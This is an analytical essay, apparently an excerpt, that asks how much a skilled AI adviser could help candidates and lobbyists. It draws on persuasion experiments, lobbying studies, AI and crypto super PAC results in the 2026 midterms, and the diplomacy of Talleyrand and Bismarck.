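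Reach is a bigger obstacle to chatbot persuasion than cost. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports two survey experiments that put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, persuading 3,000 voters to switch would cost $144,000 to $225,000, about what El-Sayed paid Daisychain. But the same experiments found that traditional methods currently reach more people.

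Suppose she has only an adviser, her ads reach half of the people who will vote, and the average draft wins over 1 in 100 of those it reaches. That is 1,500 switchers, or one point of the margin, which her 49% already includes. By choosing the best of ten drafts, the perfect adviser would add another 0.77 points if her staff had been choosing at random, or 0.31 if they had been testing drafts, and she would still lose. If only a small part of the effect lasts until polling day, as the field experiments suggest, say a tenth, the adviser adds less than a tenth of a point.

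If the Conservative gets the same help and both candidates hold 50,000 conversations with equally good chatbots, the effects cancel and she is two points behind again. If her chatbot wins over 10% of people and his wins over 8%, she gains a net 600 switchers and closes the gap by 0.4 points. If the chatbots are equally good but he can afford to reach twice as many people, she ends up four points behind. In this example, an advantage in reach matters much more than an advantage in skill. That favours whoever has the most money, including super PACs, which can raise and spend without limit in American elections.

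An adviser might help more with decisions that this arithmetic leaves out, such as whether she should drop an unpopular policy, run in a different city, or focus on winning the party's nomination. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns do change votes in primaries, and in a city where one party nearly always wins, the primary effectively chooses the mayor. Advice could also decide a race that was almost tied, since a gain of 0.24 points is enough when the margin is 0.2. It would be much less likely to win her the next five elections, unless all of them were that close.

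## Whether money and access buy policy

Companies, unions and charities hold no seats, but they try to shape laws by hiring lobbyists, funding campaigns and talking to officials, and any of them could consult an AI adviser. How much the adviser could help depends on how much lobbying achieves now. If big budgets and experienced lobbyists rarely change policy, better lobbying advice may not change it much either. And if what these groups lack is time with ministers, advice can't get it for them, because ministers decide whom to see largely by who is asking.

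Suppose a beekeepers' association with two employees wants the invented parliament to ban a pesticide. Its manufacturers, who employ twenty lobbyists, want to keep it legal.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the most thorough study of who wins such disputes. The researchers drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were trying to influence the US federal government, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed the issues for four years. Random sampling matters because newspapers mostly cover controversies and crises, as Baumgartner told Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) counted 214 "sides" on these issues, each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome.

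According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, about 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Endeavors reports that the side with more lobbyists, more political donations and bigger budgets won only half the time. The 5% figure alone would not rule out a useful advantage, because a correlation of 0.22, which explains just under 5% of the variation, could mean that the richer side won 61% of the time.

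The existing law usually survived, which favours the manufacturers because they need only prevent a change. Baumgartner argues that the status quo already contains what wealthy groups won in earlier decades. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," he told Pacific Standard in *K Street and the Status Quo*. The Cato Institute's review of the book adds that money does at least buy a part in the policy debate, since the problems of the poor hardly appeared on Congress's agenda.

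*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. It compared the views of people on median incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income and a few dozen powerful interest groups, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Support from the affluent and from the interest groups predicted adoption. The views of people on median incomes had almost no effect of their own.

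Critics have questioned how much Gilens and Page's results prove. Bashir (2015) noted that their full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that middle-income and rich people agreed on roughly 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page replied that ordinary people have little influence if they get what they want mainly when the affluent want it too.

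The two studies can be reconciled. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a few entrenched groups affect which policies pass, while the total resources on each side of an issue cancel out. If so, an adviser that helped the beekeepers spend a little more cleverly would not make them one of the entrenched groups, which owe their position to earlier victories.

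### Who gets a meeting

Lobbying usually requires access to a policymaker, as the political scientist Gleason Judd notes. Kalla and Broockman, whose review of campaign experiments found small effects on voters, tested in 2016 whether donors get more access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It randomly described them to each office as either local donors or only local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

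The requests were otherwise identical, so better wording could hardly have closed the gap. However, the experiment measured meetings, which may not change votes.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates the monetary value of access. When a US senator left office, the income of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting. It also occurred for lobbyists connected to a small group of senators who left unexpectedly, which makes it unlikely that the lobbyists' careers were fading anyway.

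Clients were evidently paying for something that disappeared when the senator left office. Part of it may have been the senator's willingness to take the lobbyist's calls, which an AI can't replace. Another part may have been knowledge of what the senator cared about and which aide to ask, some of which a good adviser could reconstruct from speeches, votes and staff lists. The study doesn't separate the two. The lobbyists also kept about three quarters of their income, perhaps because they had other contacts or because clients valued their expertise.

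### Why the returns are hard to measure

Effective lobbying can look useless when opponents spend too. Suppose that the pesticide ban has a 50% chance of passing when both sides spend the same, and that each extra €1 million moves the chance ten points in the spender's favor. If both sides spend €3 million, the chance stays at 50%. A researcher studying a hundred disputes like this one would find no link between money and results, although either side would lose 30 points if it stopped spending and the other didn't. De Figueiredo and Cameron (2015), in *Informational Lobbying and Counter-Lobbying over Budgets*, model this kind of competition formally, with rival groups choosing how much costly effort to make.

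Groups also tend to spend most when they fear losing. The manufacturers might spend nothing in a quiet year and €5 million in the year the ban nearly passes, so they would spend the most when their results were worst.

The effect of lobbying is also hard to measure because lobbyists are sometimes paid to prevent change. Suppose the ban has a 10% chance of passing each year without lobbying, and the manufacturers cut this to 5%. In any single year, the ban will probably not pass either way. Over ten years, though, the chance that it passes falls from 65% to 40%. Even a four-year study can easily miss such an effect, and a study of issues already in dispute can't include those that somebody kept off the agenda.

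Given these problems, the weak results for money do not prove that lobbying is worthless. They are still evidence against the idea that a group can buy whatever it wants, or that modestly better tactics would transform its results.

### Counting wins in the 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI groups spent about $250 million on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Roughly $170 million of that came from crypto, mostly through a network of super PACs called Fairshake. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

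The AI money came from two rival camps. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, spent more than $63 million. These totals add up to far more than $79 million, probably because they include money spent outside congressional races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

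Both camps and the crypto industry could quote respectable records. The more critical counts come from Molly White, a writer who tracks the spending.

| Who spent | Races counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 48 congressional candidates | 41 or 42 won |
| Public First | 17 congressional candidates | 10 won |
| Fairshake, by its own count | 93 races | 86 won |
| Fairshake, by White's count | 74 races with a favourite on its side | 74 won |
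| Fairshake, by White's count | 18 competitive races | 10 won |
| Crypto and AI groups together | First 12 competitive general-election races called | 9 lost, 1 mixed, 2 won |

Leading the Future's total is uncertain because two of its races were undecided when NDTV Profit reported 41 wins. In one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, its candidate Cindy Hyde-Smith lost to Scott Colom, as PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reported a week after the vote. White's two figures for Fairshake add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly short of the network's own claim.

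Safe seats explain most of the gap between these records. A donor who gave $1 to each of 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect 42 of the 48 to win, even if the donations changed no results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, meant to reward loyalty and raise a group's success rate. Days before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' spending had gone to contested general elections.

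*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve races, nine of them losses, but Leading the Future's network appears in only two, so the list is not its record. The AI and crypto groups also had different aims. Leading the Future's candidate lost the Senate race in South Carolina. In North Carolina's 1st district, it backed the Republican in her primary, and a group that wants tighter AI rules then spent against her in the general election, which she lost. One of the two wins on the list was in Colorado, where groups that favour regulation had helped Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law.

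The groups also spread their money very unevenly. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races, but more than $64 million of that went to the crypto industry's attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate for Ohio. They spent very little in some of the other defeats, such as $81,000 in Kansas.

White had listed four competitive races as too close to call, and industry-backed candidates lost at least two of them. Bill Huizenga, whom Fairshake supported, lost in Michigan. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican backed by more than $500,000 from Leading the Future's network, also lost.

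Elon Musk had much less success than the crypto and AI groups, although he gave $486 million, almost twice what they spent together. Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton, who lost the Texas Senate race with just under 43% of the vote.

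### The Bores primary

In June, the two AI camps spent against each other in the Democratic primary for a congressional district in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, an architect of New York's AI safety law, was running. Groups that favour regulation spent $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of it from Public First, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote.

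Bores's side spent more and lost, but this is less striking once the money supporting Lasher is included. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher went into the vote as the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. That brings the total to $18 million for the side that beat Bores, against $19 million for Bores's side.

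Leading the Future didn't get much for its $8 million either. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash against the attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". After the race, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what the group had spent against Bores.

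Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, a legislator in another state who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, which election results would not show. But the signal may have weakened. An article that Encode republished quotes a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate that way.

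### Where money did better

Money seems to have worked best in primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64% of it backed winners. This fits the larger effects that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries, though the groups may also have been good at picking likely winners.

The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races for the California legislature. In one district, Ada Briceño's own polling showed her well ahead of her fellow Democrat Mark Pulido in April. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, about 15 times what his own campaign spent, and he won the seat. Briceño blames that spending for her loss. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to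 Election Wins* (2026) reports that most of the industry's successes came in safe Democratic districts, where the decisive contest was between Democrats.

Donors who help candidates win don't always get the policies they want. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds in Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders oppose. The crypto industry did better after 2024, when lawmakers it had helped elect passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to the dollar. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports that the industry's next big bill, the Clarity Act, failed in the Senate in September 2026 because of Democratic opposition.

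Leading the Future may be able to succeed without passing a law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that mainly wants to prevent new rules is in the same position as the pesticide manufacturers, and friendly relations with winners in safe seats could help it more than a victory in Ohio. Brad Carson of Public First, by contrast, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

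### How much the backlash mattered

Voters had turned against AI by November. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said that it would do society more harm than good, and local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. It argues that the message must work because campaigns test messages carefully before paying to air them. However, the group campaigns against the big technology companies, and campaigns also copy one another. Still, in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Leading the Future's network had spent up to $4.8 million supporting Graham.

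The backlash probably made the AI industry's support less valuable, but the election results can't show by how much, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate while voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, and Republicans with no AI money lost as well. In a Blue Rose Research survey reported in June, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters, but in November 56% told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had been "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. People may have come to care more over the summer, or the exit poll's wording may have encouraged them to agree.

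### What an adviser could improve

Choosing better targets looks like the easiest gain. Leading the Future spent $8 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another, and Lasher's record on the issue was public. Any adviser that checked what would happen after a win should have raised this, as should the group's human consultants. In the invented parliament, the beekeepers should concentrate on Centre and Social Democrat members with orchards in their districts, because the Greens already want the ban. The beekeepers have only two employees to research 150 members, so they would benefit more from the help than the manufacturers would.

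Close elections are hard to predict. Yglesias (2026), who picked candidates for his readers to support, writes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that nobody has found a reliable way to predict results better than the polls do. Democrats did more than four points better nationally in the midterms than public information had suggested, so an adviser working from the same polls would have sent money to many of the wrong races.

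Better timing may be a cheaper improvement. De Figueiredo, in *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying*, found that lobbying in American states rises sharply while legislatures write their budgets, and that business groups drive most of the increase. The manufacturers' lobbyists know which week a committee will settle a clause, but the beekeepers may learn about it afterwards. An adviser that followed the parliamentary calendar would give the beekeepers a chance to comment in time.

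Preparing arguments is an obvious use of AI, since much of lobbying consists of giving busy legislators information. The beekeepers could get a decent estimate of crop losses in an afternoon without a consultant. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found in the same 98 issues that defenders of the status quo engage in far fewer activities than challengers, so the beekeepers have more work to do than their opponents. But the manufacturers can also produce more reports, and a legislator who receives forty competent briefings may go back to trusting the people she already knows, which would make access scarcer.

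An adviser might add most by helping to choose partners. *Partners in Advocacy*, another study of the 98 issues, found that government officials responded to the overall structure of a conflict and not to the resources of individual lobbying groups. An association with no money and no contacts can change that structure by finding others who want the same thing. The beekeepers' adviser might notice, from annual reports and voting records, that fruit growers are losing money for lack of pollinators and that their chairman used to work for the Centre's leader. The chairman can get the meeting that the beekeepers can't, if they persuade him to ask for it.

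## What Talleyrand and Bismarck won by diplomacy, and what they could not

If exceptional skill can outweigh material power, the careers of Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand and Otto von Bismarck should show it. When Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, reached the Congress of Vienna in September 1814, the four powers that had just defeated Napoleon had already agreed to keep France out of their main decisions. Less than four months later, he signed a secret alliance with two of them. Bismarck, who led Prussia's government from 1862 and Germany's from 1871, made the least populous of Europe's five great powers the strongest on the Continent.

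### A defeated power at Vienna

France had lost the war but still had about 30 million people, roughly three times as many as Prussia. Its war minister expected to have 180,000 soldiers available by January and 100,000 more by March. Under the first Treaty of Paris, signed in May 1814, France had kept its frontiers of 1792 with some additions and paid no indemnity, but a secret article left it to the victors to distribute the lands Napoleon had conquered. On 22 September, the day before Talleyrand arrived, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in writing to settle the territorial questions themselves and inform France afterwards.

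Talleyrand answered with the principle of legitimacy, by which he meant that a country belonged to its lawful ruler until he gave it up, so conquest alone could not take it from him. Pallain, in *The Correspondence of Prince Talleyrand and King Louis XVIII* (1881), calls this a "supreme expedient" for a man without material strength. The other monarchs had no better claim to their own thrones, so they could hardly reject it. It made Louis XVIII, the restored Bourbon king, a rightful ruler and their equal instead of a beaten enemy. It also protected the king of Saxony, whose country Prussia wanted.

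At his first meeting with the four, on 30 September, Talleyrand objected to a document that still called them "Allies", and they withdrew it. He then argued that only the eight countries that had signed the Treaty of Paris could prepare the congress, and that all the delegations had to approve their authority. He let the dispute become known, and the smaller German states, which resented their exclusion, met to support him. When he asked for a reference to public law in the declaration postponing the congress, the Prussians were furious. In Pallain's version, Prussia's chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, asked what public law had to do with their deliberations, and Talleyrand replied, "This — that you are here."

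Talleyrand got the reference to public law, and a committee of eight replaced the committee of six that the four allied powers had planned. But the full congress never met, and the four went on deciding the important questions in private. The small states listened to Talleyrand but gave him very little power. When Austria's foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, threatened Tsar Alexander I with an appeal to the congress, Alexander replied that he didn't care about it.

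### The quarrel over Poland and Saxony

Alexander's army already held the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state that Napoleon had created, and he intended to keep nearly all of it. Prussia, which would lose Polish territory as a result, wanted all of Saxony as compensation. The Austrians feared having Russia in Kraków and Prussia in Dresden, both close to their border.

Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, tried to unite Austria and Prussia against Russia by offering Prussia Saxony. He also argued in person with Tsar Alexander, who claimed a moral duty to the Poles. Castlereagh asked how that duty could stop at the Russian side of the new border, and Alexander replied that he already held Poland. Alexander then confronted the Prussian king, Frederick William III, who gave way at once, and Castlereagh's plan collapsed in early November. Alexander kept most of Poland, although Castlereagh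 had the better argument.

By December, Austria and Britain opposed Prussia and Russia. France had become valuable in the way the Centre is in the invented parliament, because either side would be much stronger with its support. On 16 December Metternich approached Talleyrand. At the end of the month, Hardenberg warned that Prussia would treat a refusal to recognise its rights in Saxony as a declaration of war. On 1 January, Castlereagh heard that Britain had made peace with the United States, which freed British troops. He drafted a defensive treaty, which he, Metternich and Talleyrand signed on 3 January 1815. Each promised 150,000 men if one of the others was attacked.

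Prussia backed down within days, and Saxony survived, though it lost nearly three fifths of its territory and about two fifths of its people. France joined a new Committee of Five, which met 41 times and settled most of the remaining questions. The Committee of Eight, which Talleyrand had fought for in October, met only nine times in the same period. Once France had joined the Committee of Five, he stopped demanding a general congress, which left the small states without an advocate.

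### How much was Talleyrand's doing?

On 4 January, Talleyrand sent Louis XVIII a list of the causes of this success. He put Providence first, then his own letters to Metternich and Castlereagh. The peace with America and the arrogance of Russia and Prussia came at the end.

The dates suggest that Talleyrand's success depended on a quarrel among the four allied powers, which he had done little to cause. He had the same country behind him in October as in December, and much the same arguments, but he won only changes of procedure until the four fell out. Spain offers another rough comparison. Its envoy, Pedro Labrador, supported Talleyrand and tried to imitate him, but Spain never entered the inner committee and refused to sign the final treaty. Labrador was a much worse diplomat, but Spain was also a much weaker country, so we can't tell from his failure which mattered more.

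Talleyrand did make France easy to accept as a partner. According to Les Amis de Talleyrand, an association of his admirers, he told the Dutch envoy Hans von Gagern that France asked only for a just distribution of power. Castlereagh wanted French support without French expansion, and the treaty fixed the frontiers agreed in Paris as the basis for any future settlement. If Talleyrand had demanded Belgium in return for his signature, he might have driven Britain back to Prussia. Part of his skill was seeing how little he could ask for, and an adviser could certainly help someone see that.

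Henry Kissinger, a historian who later became the American secretary of state, considered the usual story a "legend". In *The Congress of Vienna* (1956) he argued that the effectiveness of diplomacy depends partly on the power relationship between states and their domestic structure. He suggested that the legend came from the long reports Talleyrand had to write to Louis XVIII, who had stayed in Paris, and that Talleyrand's shaky position at home gave him a reason to sound indispensable in them.

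In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), Paul Schroeder attributed the settlement's success mainly to a change in the rules that statesmen accepted, including restraint in what they demanded of one another. If he was right, Talleyrand's insistence on public law may have mattered more than Kissinger's view suggests, although Talleyrand could not have made the others accept such rules if they had not been tired of war.

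The principle of legitimacy also had a drawback for France. Prussia's supporters suggested moving the king of Saxony to a new state on the left bank of the Rhine, which would have given France a weak neighbour. Talleyrand helped to reject the idea because a king whom others could move like an official was hardly legitimate, and Castlereagh opposed it because he feared the new state would fall under French influence. The land went to Prussia instead. Pallain defends the result on the grounds that Prussia took half a century to absorb these Catholic provinces. But they also helped to supply the coal and iron of the state that invaded France in 1870. Nobody at Vienna could have foreseen the Rhineland's industrial value, and a superhuman adviser in 1815 probably could not have either.

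### Napoleon comes back

In the same letter of 4 January, Talleyrand assured Louis that the coalition against France was dissolved "for ever". On 1 March, Napoleon landed in southern France with about a thousand men, and the army went over to him. On 25 March, the four powers renewed their alliance. After Waterloo, they imposed a second Treaty of Paris.

| | First treaty, May 1814 | Second treaty, November 1815 |
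|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | Those of 1792, with some additions | Roughly those of 1790 |
| Indemnity | None | 700 million francs |
| Foreign occupation | None | Up to 150,000 soldiers, for up to five years |
| Looted art | France kept most of it | The allies took much of it back |

Less than eleven months after Austria and Britain each promised 150,000 men to defend France, the allies stationed up to 150,000 men there at French expense. Talleyrand could hardly have prevented this from Vienna. His friend the Comte de Jaucourt, who was running the foreign ministry in Paris, had been sending him alarmed letters about the new government, which Pallain thinks was bringing about its own downfall. No treaty could make French soldiers fight for Louis, which is a clear example of Kissinger's point about domestic structure.

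Some of Talleyrand's work survived. Saxony remained a kingdom until 1918. The occupying troops left France in 1818, and the other great powers then readmitted it to their meetings. They probably would have done so without him, because it was difficult to keep Europe at peace for long while excluding a country of that size.

### Bismarck's army and Bismarck's diplomacy

Prussia had about 19 million people in 1862, roughly half as many as Austria or France, but its position was improving. Since 1834 it had led a customs union of German states that excluded Austria. Its industry was growing fast, and King Wilhelm I and his war minister, Albrecht von Roon, had begun to enlarge the army before Bismarck took office. Wilhelm appointed Bismarck because parliament was refusing to pay for the army reforms. Bismarck kept the army funded by collecting taxes and spending the money for four years without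 an approved budget.

Before Bismarck fought Austria in 1866, he made sure that no other great power would help it. Russia had resented Austria since the Crimean War, and Bismarck had pleased the tsar by supporting him against a Polish rising in 1863. Napoleon III of France expected a long war and hoped to gain something by mediating. Italy agreed to attack from the south, so Austria had to keep a large army there. Bismarck was less successful in Germany, where Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and several other states sided with Austria.

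Prussia's army then won the war in seven weeks. It used five railway lines to reach the front, while Austria had one. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, the two sides had roughly equal numbers, but the Prussian infantry could fire several times faster. Austria and its Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men, many of them captured, and Prussia lost about 9,000. Wilhelm and his generals wanted to annex Austrian land. After a bitter quarrel, Bismarck persuaded the king to take none, which made it easier for Austria to stay out of the next war.

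In 1870 Bismarck isolated France in much the same way. He shortened a telegram about the Prussian king's conversation with the French ambassador so that it read like a snub, and France declared war. Then he gave *The Times* an old French proposal to take over Belgium, which turned British opinion against France. Russia's tsar made clear that he would act if Austria joined the war. German railways carried about 460,000 soldiers to the frontier in 18 days, around twice as many as the French had there.

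An invented calculation shows how isolating an enemy helps. Suppose that Prussia's strength is 1.5 and that Austria and France each have 1. In battle, extra numbers usually count for more than their proportion, so take Tullock's formula with an exponent of 2. Against both rivals at once, Prussia's chance of winning is

1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 36%

Prussia's chance of beating one rival alone is 1.5² / (1.5² + 1²), or 69%, so it would win two separate wars 48% of the time. If the first victory raises its strength to 2, as the annexations and alliances of 1866 might have done, its chance in the second war is 80%, and its chance of winning both rises to 55%. Keeping the rivals apart therefore greatly improves Prussia's chances. But if Prussia's strength had been only 0.5, it would have had just a 4% chance of beating both rivals even by fighting them separately, assuming it gained no strength from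 the first victory.

Bismarck later wrote that he had known a war with France must come before Germany could unite. Like Talleyrand's reports, his memoirs probably make events look more planned than they were. The historian Otto Pflanze thought that Bismarck kept several options open for as long as he could. Pflanze also doubted that German nationalism was strong enough to unite the country without him. John Maynard Keynes credited coal and iron more than the "blood and iron" of Bismarck's famous speech. Both may be right, because somebody had to choose the moment, and only a state with an army and railways like Prussia's could make use of it.

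Bismarck also benefited because his rivals underestimated Prussia, a mistake they did not repeat after 1871. Until Königgrätz, many observers expected Austria to hold its own, so the other powers saw little need to prevent a Prussian victory.

### The warning of 1875

Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine from France and demanded five billion francs. France paid early and began to rebuild its army. In the spring of 1875, Bismarck banned the export of horses, a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight, and a German diplomat told the French ambassador that a preventive war could be justified. Bismarck may only have wanted to frighten France into slowing its rearmament. The French foreign minister, the Duc Decazes, publicized the threat as widely as he could.

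Britain and Russia, rivals in Asia that seldom agreed, both warned Berlin. Tsar Alexander II and his chancellor, Alexander Gorchakov, visited the city in May, and Bismarck assured them that he had never intended to attack. Gorchakov then let the rest of Europe believe that Russia had saved the peace, which Bismarck did not forgive.

Nobody had fired a shot, and Germany's army was as strong as before, but the powers that had stood aside in 1866 and 1870 would not do so a third time. Bismarck could no longer isolate his opponent with the methods that had worked earlier, because each of his victories had given the other powers more to fear from the next. In a note he dictated at Bad Kissingen in 1877, he described his ideal as a situation in which every power except France needed Germany and their relations with one another kept them from combining against it. From then on, he used his skill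 mainly to keep what he had.

### The alliances and the men who inherited them

Bismarck did so by making promises to powers that distrusted each other. In 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed to help each other against a Russian attack. In 1881 both joined Russia in the Three Emperors' Alliance, and in 1882 they formed a separate alliance with Italy. The alliance with Russia lapsed in 1887 as Austria and Russia quarrelled over the Balkans. To stop Russia turning to France, Bismarck then signed the secret Reinsurance Treaty, under which Germany and Russia each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third power. The promise did not apply if Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria.

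Germany also promised to support Russia's aims in Bulgaria and at the straits leading to the Black Sea. In the same year, Bismarck encouraged Britain, Austria and Italy to agree among themselves to resist those aims. The arrangement depended on secrecy and on one man, Bismarck, remembering what he had told everybody.

Wilhelm II, the young emperor, forced Bismarck out in March 1890. Russia offered to renew the Reinsurance Treaty, but Germany refused, according to GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. Bismarck's successors found the treaty's implications too complex and distrusted Russia, according to the introduction to *Terminating the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia* (1890), a memorandum by Berchem, an undersecretary at the Foreign Office. By January 1894 France and Russia had a military alliance, and Germany faced the possibility of war on two fronts.

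The Franco-Russian alliance is weaker evidence for the value of one brilliant adviser than its timing suggests. Bismarck had prevented it for twenty years and it followed within four years of his dismissal, but Germany's ties with Russia were already weakening before he left. History Home's *European History*, a teaching site, cites growing pro-French feeling in Russia and the French loans that were paying for its industrialisation. In 1887 Bismarck helped push Russia to borrow in Paris by stopping Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. His tariffs had also made it harder for Russia to sell grain in Germany. Had he stayed in office, he might have delayed the alliance for some years, though nobody can say how many.

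Kissinger made a different criticism in a 1968 essay on Bismarck, "The White Revolutionary". He argued that lasting statesmen leave institutions that people of average ability can run, and that Bismarck left a system that needed a genius in every generation. An AI adviser might ease this problem, because a leader could pass the adviser and its records on to a less gifted successor. Leo von Caprivi, who followed Bismarck, could have asked it which promises conflicted, but he could not have inherited the tsar's belief that Bismarck himself would keep his word.

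### Borrowed power

Neither Talleyrand nor Bismarck had soldiers, territory or a party of his own that could keep him in office. Both advised a ruler who could dismiss them, although they also negotiated in his name, which an advisory AI can't do. Talleyrand had unusual freedom, since he wrote his own instructions for Vienna and Louis XVIII accepted them without hesitation, according to Les Amis de Talleyrand. In September 1815, with the tsar hostile to him and a royalist majority newly elected in France, he offered his resignation. The king accepted it, and Talleyrand held no important post for fifteen years.

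Bismarck's biographer Jonathan Steinberg puts Bismarck's personality at the centre of the story and credits him with extraordinary power over other people, but also stresses that he served three monarchs, any of whom could have removed him. Bismarck spent much of his effort at persuasion on Wilhelm I. When Wilhelm resisted the alliance with Austria in 1879, Bismarck threatened to resign, and the king gave in. Threatening to resign was useless against Wilhelm's grandson, Wilhelm II, because he wanted Bismarck to go.

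Bismarck's years after his dismissal come close to a test of skill without power. He lived until 1898 with his intelligence, experience and fame intact. He attacked the government in the press and caused a scandal in 1896 by publishing the secret of the Reinsurance Treaty, but he did not change Germany's policy towards Russia. Talleyrand met a similar limit earlier in his career. As Napoleon's foreign minister, he advised moderation towards Austria, and Napoleon ignored him. He was at least as experienced as any diplomat in Europe, but that made little difference while Napoleon wanted something else.

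### The diplomats nobody remembers

People tend to study brilliant strategists who won, which makes brilliance look more powerful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred ministers serve strong states and a hundred serve weak ones, and that ten in each group are brilliant. In strong states, ordinary ministers achieve something memorable 40% of the time and brilliant ones 50%. In weak states, the figures are 5% and 10%. On average, six of the twenty brilliant ministers succeed, five of them in strong states. A reader who knows only those six will conclude that brilliance leads to success, and may not notice that it raised their chances by only five or ten percentage points.

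Success also changes how people judge skill. Before 1866, many Europeans thought Napoleon III the cleverest ruler on the Continent, and after 1870 hardly anybody did. Kissinger's warning about Talleyrand's reports applies more widely, since the people who leave the fullest accounts often have the most to gain from exaggerating their part. Successes can also go unnoticed, because a minister who quietly keeps a small country out of a war for twenty years gives biographers little to write about.

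Friedrich von Beust, Saxony's leading minister until 1866, was an able diplomat who spent years trying to unite the middle-sized German states into a group that could hold its own beside Austria and Prussia. After Prussia defeated Saxony, he became Austria's foreign minister and tried to build an alliance with France and Italy against Bismarck. The three governments negotiated until 1870 without concluding a treaty. Few people outside Germany and Austria have heard of Beust, and no one has counted the other able diplomats who failed as he did.

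## Whether rivals unite against someone who keeps winning

Beust failed to unite Bismarck's opponents, but Britain and Russia both stepped in against Bismarck in 1875. An advised politician's chance of winning many contests in a row depends on which outcome is more typical. Each win gives her more to bargain with, but it also makes her more threatening and gives the losers a common cause. If the Centre leader in the invented parliament wins the finance ministry, then the premiership, and then a vote to redraw the constituencies, the Conservatives and the Social Democrats may come to agree that she must not win again, even if they agree on little else.

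International relations scholars have studied this problem the most. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, disagree about whether a state becomes safer by growing stronger. *The Security Curve and International Politics* contrasts John Mearsheimer's view that states have good reason to accumulate power with the view that expansion is often futile or self-defeating.

### What makes others unite

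Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known argument that others will unite. No higher authority protects states from one another, so they fear any state that might come to rule the rest. They respond by building up their own strength or by forming alliances. Waltz calls it balancing when states join the weaker side against a strong state, and bandwagoning when they join the strong one. He thought balancing so reliable that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another".

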